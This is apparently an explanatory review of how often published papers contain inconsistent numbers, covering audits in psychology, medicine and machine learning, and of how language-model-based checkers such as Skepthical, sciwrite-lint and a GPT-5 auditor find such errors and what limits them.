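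In *Do not make clinical decisions based on abstracts of healthcare research*, Nascimento, Ostelo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 22 surveys of trials and systematic reviews, and all 22 exceeded their threshold of 5% inconsistency. Much of what they count as inconsistency is either spin (an interpretation that flatters the results) or information missing from the abstract. For example, the 82.8% rate for anaesthesia trials reflects items that the articles reported but the abstracts left out, which is hard to avoid in a few hundred words.

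Their highest figure for cancer research, 84%, comes from an odds ratio rather than a count of abstracts. A survey found that trials without a significant main result were more likely to have a slanted conclusion, with an odds ratio of 5.2. Nascimento and colleagues turned this into a percentage by dividing it by one plus itself (5.2 / 6.2 = 84%). That formula converts odds, but an odds ratio only compares the odds in two groups. For example, odds of 0.52 and 0.1 also have a ratio of 5.2, but they correspond to 34% and 9% of abstracts.

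The difference between broad and narrow definitions of inconsistency is clearest when both are applied to the same sample. Kamel and El-Sobky (2023), in *Reporting quality of abstracts and inconsistencies with full text articles*, examined 55 articles on children's orthopaedics. In 39 (71%), the abstract omitted criteria for including or excluding patients that the article gave. The abstract and the article gave conflicting numbers for the patients or their disease in only six (11%). Overall, the medical studies suggest that roughly one to three papers in ten contain conflicting numbers.

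### A quarter of a million p-values

Checking papers by hand is slow, and none of these samples exceeds a few hundred articles. Nuijten and colleagues used statcheck, a program that recomputes p-values automatically, to check 30,717 articles published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. The program could read 258,105 results, which came from 16,695 of the articles.

| Counted over | At least one inconsistency, or inconsistent | Decision error |
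|---|---|---|
| 258,105 p-values | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| 16,695 papers with readable results | 49.6% | 12.9% |
| All 30,717 papers | 26.9% | 7.0% |

The middle row gives the audit's best-known results, that half of papers contain an inconsistent p-value and one in eight contains a possible decision error. The figures in the bottom row are minimums, because statcheck could not read anything in the other 14,022 papers.

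Inconsistencies affect a larger share of papers than of p-values because a paper with many p-values has many chances to contain one. If each p-value had a 10% chance of being inconsistent, 10% of papers with one p-value would contain an inconsistency, compared with 88% of papers with 20. A journal can therefore rank high on one measure and low on the other. Of the eight journals, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the largest share of papers with an inconsistency, 57.6%, yet on average only 9.0% of the p-values in its papers were inconsistent, one of the lowest rates. Its share of papers was high because they contained more tests, with a median of 19. If errors fell at random at that 9.0% rate, a paper with 19 results would have an 83% chance of containing at least one. The actual 57.6% is well below that, which suggests that errors cluster in certain papers.

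The trend also depends on whether one counts p-values or papers. In the five journals with articles available for the whole period, the share of inconsistent p-values stayed level or fell, but in two of them the share of papers with at least one inconsistency rose. Papers in these two journals averaged 10–15 readable results in 1985 and about 30 in 2013, so a typical paper had more chances to contain an inconsistency even though each p-value was no less reliable. Decision errors became slightly less common.

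Most decision errors made a result look significant when it was not. Nuijten and colleagues found such errors in 1.56% of the p-values reported as significant and 0.97% of those reported as non-significant. Papers reported nearly four times as many significant results as non-significant ones, so these rates imply roughly 3,080 errors that made a result look significant and 510 that made one look non-significant. The six-to-one imbalance comes more from the larger number of significant results than from their higher error rate.

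The effect on the literature as a whole was small. In the audit, 76.6% of printed p-values were significant, compared with 74.4% of recomputed ones. Nuijten and colleagues attribute the 2.2 percentage-point difference to decision errors, but these seem too rare to explain all of it, since they make up 1.4% of p-values and some of them report a significant result as nonsignificant. The rest may come from results that statcheck accepted as one-tailed tests or rounding differences, but whose ordinary two-tailed p-value is above .05.

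Medicine shows signs of the same tilt. *Believability of relative risks and odds ratios in abstracts* found 29 trials with a p-value from .04 up to .05 in the abstract, but only five with one from .05 up to .06. The author could recheck 27 of these trials. Of the 23 results reported as significant, four were wrong and another nine were doubtful or debatable. Of the four reported as non-significant, one was actually significant. Too few results were rechecked to compare error rates in the two directions, but the excess of p-values just below .05 is hard to explain by chance.

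Smaller audits mostly found rates similar to the large one's. Nuijten and colleagues list seven earlier audits, and in six of them the share of papers with at least one inconsistency ranged from about a third to 63%. The exception is a psychiatry audit, for which they report inconsistencies in 10.1% of papers but 14.3% of results. The audit covered 345 papers and 5,464 results, so those percentages would mean about 780 inconsistencies in 35 papers, or 22 per paper, when the average paper had only 16 results. One of the percentages is probably misprinted or calculated from a different base.

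In Nuijten and Polanin's audit of meta-analyses, 39.1% of the 87 that statcheck could read had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 8% had a decision error.

### Impossible means

Nick Brown and James Heathers tried GRIM, their test for impossible means, on 260 psychology articles published between 2011 and 2015. They chose articles containing the word "Likert", a common kind of rating scale, because such scales produce whole-number answers. They set aside 189, mostly because the articles reported nothing GRIM could test or had samples too large for it. Of the remaining 71 articles, 36 had at least one mean that looked impossible for the stated sample size.

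Those 36 papers are 51% of the testable papers and 14% of all 260. Brown and Heathers found only one or two wrong numbers, probably typing errors, in 15 of them. In five, the errors might affect the main results, or the results made no sense as described. The other 16 had more errors, and in some of these more than half of the testable values were impossible.

The match with statcheck's 49.6% is a coincidence, because the two audits test different numbers in different papers. Inconsistency rates are much lower when counted per number rather than per paper. For example, 5% of variables had mismatched counts in the spine trials that Bolland and colleagues checked.

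### The dispute over statcheck's accuracy

The large audit depends on statcheck's flags being right, which psychologists have debated since 2016. Statcheck's developers tested it against errors that people had found by hand, most fully in *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies*, a 2017 working paper. Nuijten and Polanin put its accuracy in these tests at 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on the settings and on what counts as an error. Its recall (which they call sensitivity) was 85.3% to 100%, and it passed 96.0% to 100% of correct results.

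All these figures cover only the results that statcheck extracted. In the first comparison, it extracted 67.5% of the results that people had found in 49 papers. A later estimate on the LSE Impact Blog (2018) was roughly 60%.

Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, objected to the program's false flags on corrected p-values. The German Psychological Society (DGP, 2016) repeated the objection in a letter about the harm a public false flag can do to an author. According to Böschen, Schmidt later used the developers' own evaluation data to calculate a recall of only 52% and a φ of .54. φ is the correlation between the program's verdicts and the truth, and it is 0 for a useless checker and 1 for a perfect one.

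Statcheck can have an accuracy of 96% on the results it reads but a recall of only 52% across a set of papers, because it doesn't read every result. Suppose the papers contain 1,000 results, of which 50 are wrong, and Statcheck reads 600, including 30 of the wrong ones. At the lower end of the developers' figures, it catches 26 of those 30, which is 52% of all 50 errors, and wrongly flags 23 of the 570 correct results it reads.

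| Score | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on results it read | 573 of 600 | 95.5% |
| Recall on results it read | 26 of 30 | 87% |
| Recall on all results | 26 of 50 | 52% |
| Precision | 26 of 49 | 53% |

Over all 1,000 results, φ is .50, also close to Schmidt's figure. The developers' scores exclude results that statcheck didn't read, while Schmidt apparently counts errors in those results as missed. At the upper end of the developers' figures, statcheck would catch all 30 errors in the results it read, with no false flags, but its recall over all 1,000 results would still be 60%.

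Accuracy is the least useful of these scores. A program that passed every result without checking any would classify 570 of the 600 correctly, an accuracy of 95%. In the example, accuracy is above 95% even though nearly half of the flags are false.

The hand-checked sample of 49 papers gives a more direct idea of how many flags are false. Statcheck flagged 56 p-values in it. Eleven were printed as "p = .000", which the hand checkers had accepted, and another 11 were p-values that the authors had corrected for multiple testing. The hand check therefore supports at most 34 of the flags, a precision of 61%, or 76% if the "p = .000" cases are excluded.

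Nuijten and colleagues reply that corrections are too rare to distort the audit. They searched all 30,717 articles for "Bonferroni", the most familiar correction, and found it in only 96. But authors can use other corrections, or correct without naming the method. A sample of 49 papers contained 11 corrected p-values, which suggests that the search missed many cases, even if all 11 came from one paper.

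One-tailed tests also cause false flags. The 2015 audit used statcheck's search for words such as "one-tailed", but Böschen notes that this search is off by default. *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, part of the program's manual, describes a case where statcheck flags a correct p-value even with the search on. Suppose researchers predict a positive difference and get t(30) = −1.00. The correct one-tailed p-value is .84, but statcheck accepts only .33 or half of that, so it flags .84 as an error.

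Böschen, who wrote a rival program for extracting results, also says that the faults he found cast doubt on past audits. At least one of these faults, mistaking other squared statistics for chi-square, hardly matters in those audits. Statcheck's developers searched the 258,105 results for squared t and F statistics misread in this way and found 173, or 0.07%.

Missed results matter less to an audit than to someone checking a single paper. If the results statcheck can't read are wrong about as often as the ones it can, the estimated error rate per p-value stays the same. False flags raise that estimate. In the 49 papers, the share of inconsistent p-values was 7.2% according to statcheck and 4.3% according to the hand check. If the large audit overcounted to the same degree, its 9.7% would really be about 6%, though this is a rough estimate from a small sample. The figure for decision errors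 seems more reliable, since statcheck put it at 1.0% and the hand check at 0.9%.

### Causes and consequences

An audit can estimate how common a detectable error is, but it can seldom determine from the printed numbers how the error arose. Brown and Heathers learned more than most auditors by requesting the data behind the 21 papers with the more serious GRIM problems. For nine papers, they received the data or enough information to check the means. All nine contained at least one real error, and three needed formal corrections.

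The causes were mundane. Several papers gave the wrong sample size, for instance because the authors had dropped participants from the analysis but not from the reported total. In one, a spreadsheet formula covered the wrong cells, so it counted one group's mean and standard deviation as two more participants when averaging the next group. In another, the flagged means were correct, because Brown and Heathers had overlooked that the measure combined several questions. That paper did have other errors. Five authors refused to share their data and seven others never supplied it, so nobody knows whether the inconsistencies in their papers had equally innocent causes.

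The statcheck audit offers only indirect evidence about intent. About 86% of the inconsistent p-values left the result on the same side of .05, and an author gains nothing by printing .37 instead of .38. Decision errors are more suspicious because they more often made a result significant than nonsignificant. Some authors may round p-values down on purpose, as about one in five psychologists admitted doing in an earlier survey. Authors may also be less likely to recheck a result they were hoping for. Even if authors were unbiased, journals could produce the same pattern by more often accepting papers in which an accidental error made the result significant. Nuijten and colleagues also cite a finding that papers with more reporting errors tended to come from authors who would not share their data, which is consistent with both carelessness and concealment.

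A decision error does not always change a paper's conclusion. If an author types F(2, 56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03 and correctly reports p < .001, statcheck records a decision error even though the result is significant. The program also cannot distinguish a test of the main hypothesis from a routine check that participants understood their instructions. Someone would have to read each of the 2,150 papers with a decision error, and in many cases obtain the data, to learn how many reached a wrong conclusion.

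## How checkers built on language models work

A language model can find a 12% gain claimed in an abstract and two accuracies in a table, and recognise that they concern the same quantity. Checkers such as the GPT-5 Paper Correctness Checker, which researchers have run on machine-learning papers, depend on this ability. Statcheck and mlscorecheck could not make this connection, because authors word such claims in many ways and put the supporting numbers in different places. Statcheck recomputes only results that match its pattern, and mlscorecheck needs someone to type in the scores.

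Take an invented machine-learning paper with this sentence in its abstract:

> Our method achieves a 12% relative gain in accuracy over the baseline on 1,200 exam questions.

The results are in a table with the caption "Accuracy (%) on 1,000 exam questions":

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.0 |
| Our method | 71.4 |

The table shows a gain of 6.4 points over 65.0, or 9.8%, and the number of questions also differs. To find both problems, a checker has to read the file, pick out the numbers, work out which ones belong together and compare them.

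Two well-documented systems take different approaches. Besides its benchmark, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* presents Skepthical, an AI reviewer with four modules that run in parallel. One gives the paper a general review, one checks the mathematics with computer algebra, one compares claims about cited papers with the papers themselves, and one checks the numbers. Each module is a chain of language models, and most also use ordinary software. Skepthical takes about 24 minutes to review a typical 12-page astrophysics paper. The other system, Samsonau's sciwrite-lint, runs on a researcher's own computer, so an unpublished manuscript never leaves it. It sends a fixed series of questions to Qwen3 8B, a small language model that anyone can download.

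### Reading the file

Many scientists write their papers in LaTeX, a typesetting code that marks where each table cell begins and ends. A PDF mostly stores characters and their positions on the page, so software has to infer the rows and columns of a table. Skepthical's number-checking models read the PDF. Sciwrite-lint accepts either format. It cleans up the text before passing it to its language model, for example by replacing citations and cross-references with short markers, so that leftover code doesn't cause mistaken flags.

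Tables are a common source of reading errors. *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction Using The SciEx Framework* (2025) lists merged cells, headers within headers and poor scans among the reasons models lose values or assign them to the wrong column. A program can also miss a table entirely. In *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025), Soric, Manolescu and colleagues compared 15 methods on the whole task of finding and reading tables, because a mistake in locating a table carries over into reading its structure. They also included pages without tables, which earlier benchmarks had left out. Only 14% of the pages in their arXiv collection contained a table, and testing only those pages would not measure how often a program reports tables that do not exist.

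Some of the most damaging errors in reading tables change only one character. *Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper, 2026) tests 21 programs on 451 tables and describes a lost decimal point that turned 1.12 into 112 and a lost minus sign that turned −2.8 into 2.8. Such errors barely lower the usual scores for table reading, which compare text and layout, so a program can score well and still pass wrong numbers to a checker.

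In the invented paper, a lost decimal point would turn 65.0 into 650 and the gain into a loss of 89%, which a person would quickly recognise as a misreading. Reading a score from the wrong column could do more harm. If the next column held a baseline score of 63.8 on another test, the checker might use it, calculate a gain of 11.9%, which rounds to 12%, and pass the false claim.

### Picking out the numbers

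*PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a tool that gives feedback on drafts. Before the tool checks anything, a model lists every claim that someone could verify, because the tool cannot check a claim it has not identified.

Skepthical's numerics module is more selective. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately read the PDF and list numerical statements to check. For each statement, they record the kind of check it needs, the number exactly as printed, and an exact quotation of at least eight consecutive words that includes the number. For the invented abstract, the quotation could be "a 12% relative gain in accuracy over the baseline".

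A short Python program then compares the two lists and keeps a statement only if the quotation, the number and the kind of check all match. Next, a third model, GPT-4.1, receives the quotation and the kind of check, but not the number, and extracts the number from the quotation. The statement goes on to the arithmetic only if this number matches the earlier one.

These steps remove most invented and misread numbers. The third model receives only the quotation, so it would not detect a digit that was already wrong there. Such an error would reach it only if both extractors made the same mistake.

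Requiring both extractors to agree means that some real errors are never checked arithmetically. If each extractor independently listed 80% of the checkable statements, only 64% would appear on both lists. Skepthical puts statements that only one extractor found into a separate list of unverified items. A statement that both found can also go unchecked if they label it differently. For example, one extractor might label the 12% a ratio and the other a percentage of a stated quantity.

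In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Skepthical's reviews of astrophysics papers caught 36 planted numerical errors, 27 of them in the section written by the numerics module. The module missed the other nine, which appeared elsewhere in the reviews, because it had never selected the statements containing them. The 27-to-9 split is approximate because a language model produced it in a single pass.

### Deciding which numbers belong together

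Matching equal values is not enough, because, as Shin, Xie and Albanie (2023) noted in an early attempt to verify copied table values with GPT-4, one value can appear in several cells and one result can appear in different units. Skepthical's numerics module and sciwrite-lint both narrow the task by looking for set kinds of conflict. Each happens to have eleven:

| What the checker compares | Skepthical's numerics module | sciwrite-lint |
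|---|---|---|
| Abstract and body | Numbers | Factual claims |
| Totals | Table rows, table columns, other sums | Stated totals and their parts |
| Percentages | Adding up to 100; share of a stated quantity | Adding up to 100 |
| Counts | Whole numbers that should be equal | Sample sizes in different sections |
| Other numbers | Ratios, differences, repeated constants, rounded values | Text against tables |
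| Wording | – | Statistics against their interpretation; causal claims against study design |
| Figures | – | Caption against image; text against image; axis labels against text; figure data against tables |

Sciwrite-lint gives its model the whole paper for each of these checks. It also compares sections two at a time, looking for numbers or claims that change from one to the other.

Skepthical has an extra step to find conflicts between distant parts of a paper. After the arithmetic, GPT-5.5 reads the whole PDF again, together with the results so far. It looks for quantities that have different values in different places and for errors that both extractors missed. It has to support each finding with a quotation, and the program discards any finding whose quotation is not in the paper. The report marks the remaining findings as not mechanically verified.

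This step could find a conflict like the one between 1,200 and 1,000 questions. But a genuine quotation proves only that the number is in the paper. The authors might have set aside 200 of the 1,200 questions to tune their method and tested it on the rest. If they explain this in the text, the flag is a false positive.

The 12% could be a false positive for a similar reason. If the paper is comparing its method with an older baseline that scored 63.8, the claim is correct and the checker chose the wrong row.

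### Doing the arithmetic

Skepthical has a fixed Python function for each of its eleven kinds of check, and another fixed rule grades the severity of a failure. A checker that calculates in code can leave a record like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "a 12% relative gain in accuracy over the baseline" |
| Numbers used | 71.4 (our method), 65.0 (baseline) |
| Formula | (71.4 − 65.0) / 65.0 |
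| Result | 9.8% |
| Range allowing for rounding | 9.7% to 10.0% |
| Range that a printed 12% allows | 11.5% to 12.5% |
| Verdict | Inconsistent |

Anyone can repeat this calculation by hand. A reader who knows that the authors meant the older baseline can also see where the checker went wrong.

A model that reads the paper in one go may also report that the gain should be 9.8% and show a calculation. But the calculation is also generated text and need not reflect how the model reached its verdict. A second run may give a different answer. The difference between the two approaches matters most when the model reports no problem, because the reader then has no list of the numbers it compared. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* makes a similar case for Skepthical's code, even though some single models caught about as many of the planted numerical errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues likewise used fixed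 rules to trace numbers in AI-produced papers, because they argued that a trained model would itself need checking.

Even when code does the arithmetic, choosing the formula takes judgement. A rise in accuracy from 65.0% to 71.4% can be described as a gain of 6.4 percentage points, a relative gain of 9.8%, or an 18% cut in the error rate (from 35.0% to 28.6%). The code also has to allow for rounding, or it would flag a paper that correctly rounds the 9.8% gain to 10%.

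Samsonau's stated principle is to use ordinary code where possible and the language model only where a task requires understanding language. But sciwrite-lint uses the model to check whether percentages add up to 100 and whether totals match their parts. Ordinary code could do this arithmetic exactly once the model had found the numbers. Each finding comes with an explanation from the model, but that explanation isn't a record of a calculation. Samsonau uses a fixed version of the model so that a company's updates won't change the results, which makes a run easier to repeat.

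*ReasFlow* (2026) describes an AI system for research in applied mathematics. The system prompts a model to score a paper's numerical consistency out of 30 and to deduct heavily for conflicting numbers. The score alone would not show an author which numbers to correct.

Another option is an agent that can write code but does not have to, so it leaves a record of only the calculations it runs. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the astrophysics papers and tools that included Python. The agent wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts across the whole set of reviews when given Skepthical's full instructions, and none when given a one-sentence request for a referee report.

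### Reading the figures

In sciwrite-lint, a vision model (a language model that also accepts images) writes a description of each figure. Qwen3 8B then compares the descriptions with the captions, text and tables. It doesn't receive the images, so it cannot detect anything the descriptions leave out. Many plotting programs save charts as drawing instructions instead of images, and sciwrite-lint misses these charts if it has only the PDF.

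Vision models read many simple charts well, but often not precisely enough for arithmetic. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) tested nine models on extracting the numbers from 300 synthetic charts. Their F1 scores ranged from 79% to 96% when any reading within 5% of the true value counted as correct, even if the model had assigned it to the wrong series. On a second set, mostly horizontal bar charts, six of the models scored 57% to 89% with the same 5% tolerance and 32% to 83% with a 1% tolerance.

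Suppose the invented paper showed its two accuracies only as bars without printed values. If the checker's readings of the bars were up to 5% off, the calculated gain could be anything from slightly below zero to 21%. Even with readings within 1%, it could be anywhere from 7.7% to 12.1%, so the checker could not rule out the 12% in the abstract. Reading values off bars lets a checker find large contradictions, such as a rise described in the text as a fall, but not a difference of two percentage points.

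When models read charts, misread values are a bigger problem than misread labels. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction (2026)*, label errors affected at most 1.4% of data points for any model, while GPT-5.1 got 22.8% of the values wrong. Area and line charts were harder than bar charts, because the model has to estimate values along a curve.

Models can also become less accurate as their output gets longer. In *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026) asked five models to list every point in dense scatter plots from biomedical papers. The share of listed points that matched a real one was 10 to 22 percentage points lower in the last quarter of the output than in the first. Models sometimes copied an earlier series, invented a regular grid of points or put points in empty parts of a chart. The output still had the right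 format, so a program that checked only the format would accept it, and a checker might then compare invented data with a real table.

Before reading any values, a checker has to decide which figure to compare with which statement. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 31 manuscripts from PRISMM-Bench. In each manuscript, a human reviewer had documented a contradiction between the text and a figure or table. Six models reviewed the full manuscripts without being told that anything was wrong. Of 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure or table, but only 3.3% identified the contradiction.

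In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the request | Reviews that identified the contradiction |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| Naming the figure, without saying it was flawed | 20.4% |
| Letting the model first choose which figures to check | 4.8% |

A general instruction to look for contradictions did not help either. When the models chose which figures to examine, their top three choices included the flawed figure in only 34% of runs. All these success rates are probably too high, because the grading was lenient. Two of the researchers rechecked a sample from the first run, and both confirmed only 10 of the 19 accepted diagnoses they could judge. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the strongest available.

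Sciwrite-lint describes every figure it can extract and includes all the descriptions in its checks, so it doesn't need to choose among them. This should help, but about four in five reviews missed the contradiction even when the request named the right figure.

### Removing false flags

Most of the safeguards in Skepthical's numerics module come before the arithmetic. They test whether the models read a number correctly, but do much less to test whether two numbers should agree. If both extractors linked the 12% to the wrong baseline, the arithmetic would fail and the flag would go into the report. The mathematics module adds a step in which another model reviews the result of each check and classifies the statement as passing, failing or uncertain.

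A similar step for numbers could look elsewhere in the paper for an explanation of a flagged number, such as the 200 questions set aside for tuning, but it could also dismiss real errors. The checker with 25 flags found 15 of the 20 errors in the papers. If a second pass removed eight of its ten false flags but also three of the real ones, precision would rise from 60% to 86%, while recall would fall from 75% to 60%.

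Samsonau describes no second pass for sciwrite-lint's consistency checks. The program keeps its own failures, such as a file it could not read, separate from its findings about the paper, so users can tell a check that found nothing from one that never ran.

### How Samsonau tested sciwrite-lint

Samsonau tested sciwrite-lint on 30 papers from arXiv and bioRxiv, a similar server for biology. He planted 68 errors, and the program found 67, a recall of 98.5%. But all 68 were fake citations or broken cross-references, which ordinary code detects without a language model, so the test doesn't measure how well the numerical checks work.

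The full program finished on 27 of the papers and produced 1,755 findings, of which 1,592 were about the existence or details of references. Claude Sonnet, another of Anthropic's models, then judged up to 20 of the top findings for each paper, 379 in all. It rated 14% as true, 60% as false and 26% as uncertain. Samsonau attributes most of the false findings to the reference lookups, which he has since changed. He gives no separate figure for the consistency checks, so their precision on real papers is unknown.

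He also reports a test with 62 planted figure errors. Users can choose between two vision models, and the larger one detected all of the errors while the smaller one detected 85%. He has not yet tested at scale how often the later comparison with captions and text raises false flags.

Samsonau suggests that small models may be better suited to checking than large ones, because a large model's stronger expectations could bias it against a paper with a surprising result. His evidence comes from other tasks, such as fact-checking, and the larger model did better in his own figure test.

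## Error rates found in machine-learning papers

Researchers have looked for errors in machine-learning papers in two ways. Some have tested arithmetically whether the scores reported for a classifier are possible. These audits cover about 160 papers and only one kind of error, but an impossible score is strong evidence of an error. A larger audit used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers for mistakes of any kind, from false theorems to wrong figure numbers, but nobody has confirmed most of the mistakes it reported.

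### Software that predicts bugs

In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) audited 49 papers from 2000 to 2018 on software defect prediction, which uses machine learning to identify the parts of a program that are likely to contain bugs. They had collected the papers for a review and noticed that a surprising number contained scores that were inconsistent with each other. The papers contained 2,456 results in total. The median paper had 12, but one had 751.

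The auditors rebuilt a confusion matrix from each set of printed scores using DConfusion, the older tool that Fazekas and Kovács criticise for its handling of rounding and averaging. They then applied six rules and counted a result as inconsistent if it broke any of them. For example, every score must lie within its possible range, and the share of buggy parts in the matrix must match the share the paper gives for its data.

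| Outcome | Results | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 262 | 10.7% |
| Checkable and consistent | 1,479 | 60.2% |
| Not checkable | 715 | 29.1% |

The 10.7% is a share of all results, including those that nobody could check. Of the 1,741 checkable results, 15.0% are inconsistent. However, the paper's text gives 823 uncheckable results instead of 715, which would raise the share to 16.0%. The paper does not explain the difference, but both counts could be right if 108 results broke a rule that does not need a full matrix, such as the one about possible ranges.

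Rounding probably caused few false flags here, because Shepperd and colleagues let a recalculated score differ from the printed one by up to 0.05. Averaging could cause more. If a model has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 on one dataset, and the reverse on another, its F1 is 0.18 on both, and so is its average F1. Someone who recalculated F1 from the average precision and average recall, both 0.5, would get 0.5 and suspect an error. Some flags are certainly real, though. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) report in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* that when DConfusion's developers tried it on example papers, the authors confirmed that a typing error had caused the problem.

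The best-known figure from the 2019 audit, that 22 of the 49 papers (45%) contained errors, combines two kinds of error. Sixteen papers had inconsistent scores, and seven ran many significance tests without correcting for the number of tests. One paper had both problems. Failing to correct is bad practice, but it doesn't make a paper's numbers contradict each other, so the share of papers with an inconsistency is 33%, or 46% of the 35 papers that gave enough information for a check.

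Shepperd and colleagues also write that 22 of those 35 papers contained errors, but their table shows 19. The other three were among the papers too incomplete to check.

The share of inconsistent results depends heavily on a few papers with many results. The 16 inconsistent papers averaged 16 inconsistent results each, more than the median paper's total number of results. The paper with 751 results supplied 31% of the sample, so the 10.7% figure could change a lot depending on whether its scores passed.

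Destefanis and colleagues, who include most of the 2019 team, later drew a random sample of 101 defect-prediction papers from 2019 to 2023. They found 427 issues, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none. These figures are not comparable with those from the first audit, which counted different things. The most common issues were a missing link to the code (82 papers), scores that can mislead when bugs are rare (68) and no information on how much results varied (59). Fifty papers lost a point for being behind a paywall. None of the nine types of issue is an inconsistency, and Destefanis and colleagues say they did not check the confusion matrices.

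Uncorrected multiple testing is the only error that appears in both audits. It affected seven of the 13 papers that used significance tests in the first audit and 18 of 46 in the second, but these samples are too small to establish that the rate fell.

In the newer audit, a typical paper tested five models on ten datasets with three scores, which makes 150 numbers to check. More than half of the papers reported AUC, a score that the arithmetic tests cannot check. Destefanis and colleagues recommend publishing every confusion matrix, which would let readers recalculate most of the other scores directly.

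### Medical images and premature births

Fazekas and Kovács applied their tests to three medical problems. In the first, a program marks the blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Researchers compare their programs on the same 20 test images but don't all score the same pixels, which makes the results hard to rank. Each photograph shows the retina as a disc on a dark rectangle, and about 30% of the pixels lie outside the disc. Some researchers score only the disc and others score the whole rectangle, usually without saying which.

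The choice matters because a program can easily recognise that the dark border contains no vessels. If it correctly classifies every pixel in the border and 95% of the pixels in the disc, its accuracy over the whole image is 96.5%, which is 1.5 percentage points higher than its accuracy in the disc, although it has found no more vessels.

Fazekas and Kovács tested the scores in 100 papers under both assumptions. About 30% of the scores were impossible under either. Each of the others fitted only one, which showed which pixels the researchers had counted. Rankings in these papers therefore compared scores calculated from different sets of pixels. Fazekas and Kovács give 30% as the share of scores, but Destefanis and colleagues cite it as the share of papers with inconsistencies. The two shares can differ widely, as the psychology audits showed.

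The second problem is predicting premature birth from electrical signals from the womb. The public dataset has 38 recordings from women who gave birth early and 262 from women who did not. One paper reported an average accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 over five folds. These scores look wrong even without software. Because most recordings are negative, accuracy should be close to specificity, at about 0.966. The reported accuracy is instead roughly halfway between sensitivity and specificity, as it would be if the two classes were about the same size.

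Uneven folds could shift the average, so Fazekas and Kovács tested all 918 ways of dividing the recordings into five folds. None could produce the reported scores. The paper they were checking said that artificial cases had raised the number of positives to 244, so they repeated the test with that number. This time there were about 2.6 million possible divisions, and the 962nd they tried could produce the scores.

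That division is strange, with 100 positives and a single negative in one fold. It also gives a sensitivity of 0.9138 and a specificity of 0.9732 after ordinary rounding, so it fits only if we allow that the reported scores were rounded up. A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion better. If the model got 223 of 244 positives and 255 of 262 negatives right, all three scores match to the last digit.

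*Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) had already explained how such scores arise. Researchers often add artificial positives, modelled on the real ones, to help a program learn a rare class. If they do this before dividing the data, near-copies of the same recording end up in both the training and test sets, so the program is partly tested on cases it has already seen. Establishing this required rebuilding the methods of 11 papers. Fazekas and Kovács used the consistency test to reach the same diagnosis from three printed numbers, but they describe this for only one of the 11 papers, and they already knew its flaw. This single case shows what the test can do but doesn't provide an error rate.

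For the third problem, classifying photographs of skin lesions, Fazekas and Kovács took the ten most-cited papers from a survey. Seven reported enough to test. Of their 139 sets of scores, 30 were inconsistent. Five of the seven papers had at least one inconsistent set, but two papers accounted for 24 of the 30. In one of these, all 20 sets failed, even when Fazekas and Kovács assumed that the authors had swapped accuracy with specificity or had left out one class of lesion. The other is the paper that used an unusual definition of sensitivity. Without those two papers, 6 of 111 sets (5%) were inconsistent, and Fazekas and Kovács think these may be typing errors.

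| Subject | Papers with checkable scores | Inconsistent scores | Papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software defects | 35 | 262 of 1,741 (15%) | 16 |
| Retinal vessels | 100 | about 30% | not given |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 30 of 139 (22%) | 5 |

All three rates are higher than the 9.7% of p-values that statcheck flagged in psychology. But the people who audited papers on defect prediction and retinal vessels had already seen signs of trouble there, and the skin-lesion sample is tiny, so the figures are poor guides to machine learning as a whole. Many of the failures also come from undisclosed methods rather than miscopied numbers, and undisclosed methods may be the more serious fault for someone who wants to compare two programs.

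### GPT-5 as an auditor

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, went well beyond classifier scores. They sampled 2,500 papers from the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences and from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). Their checker works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the paper and lists objective mistakes, meaning those with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a claim that contradicts a table. Its instructions exclude matters of judgement such as novelty, writing quality and the design of experiments.
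2. GPT-5 checks each item again and removes those it considers false. It marks a flag as substantive if the mistake could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a typical reader.
3. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, assigns each flag to one of four categories.
4. GPT-5 suggests a correction or answers that there is no immediate fix.

Skepthical's numerics module lacks a filter like the second step, but Bianchi and colleagues don't describe using code to do the arithmetic. Checking a paper costs less than $0.50, so the whole audit would have cost at most $1,250.

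| Venue | Papers | Flags per paper | Change over time | Papers with a substantive flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.49 | 4.1 (2018) to 5.2 (2025) | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 4.68 | 3.8 (2021) to 5.9 (2025) | 30.8% |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.28 | 5.0 (2022–23) to 5.5 (2025) | 36.0% |

The checker raised an average of 4.66 flags per paper overall, which is consistent, within rounding, with the three averages in the table. It flagged at least one item in 2,481 of the 2,500 papers (99.2%).

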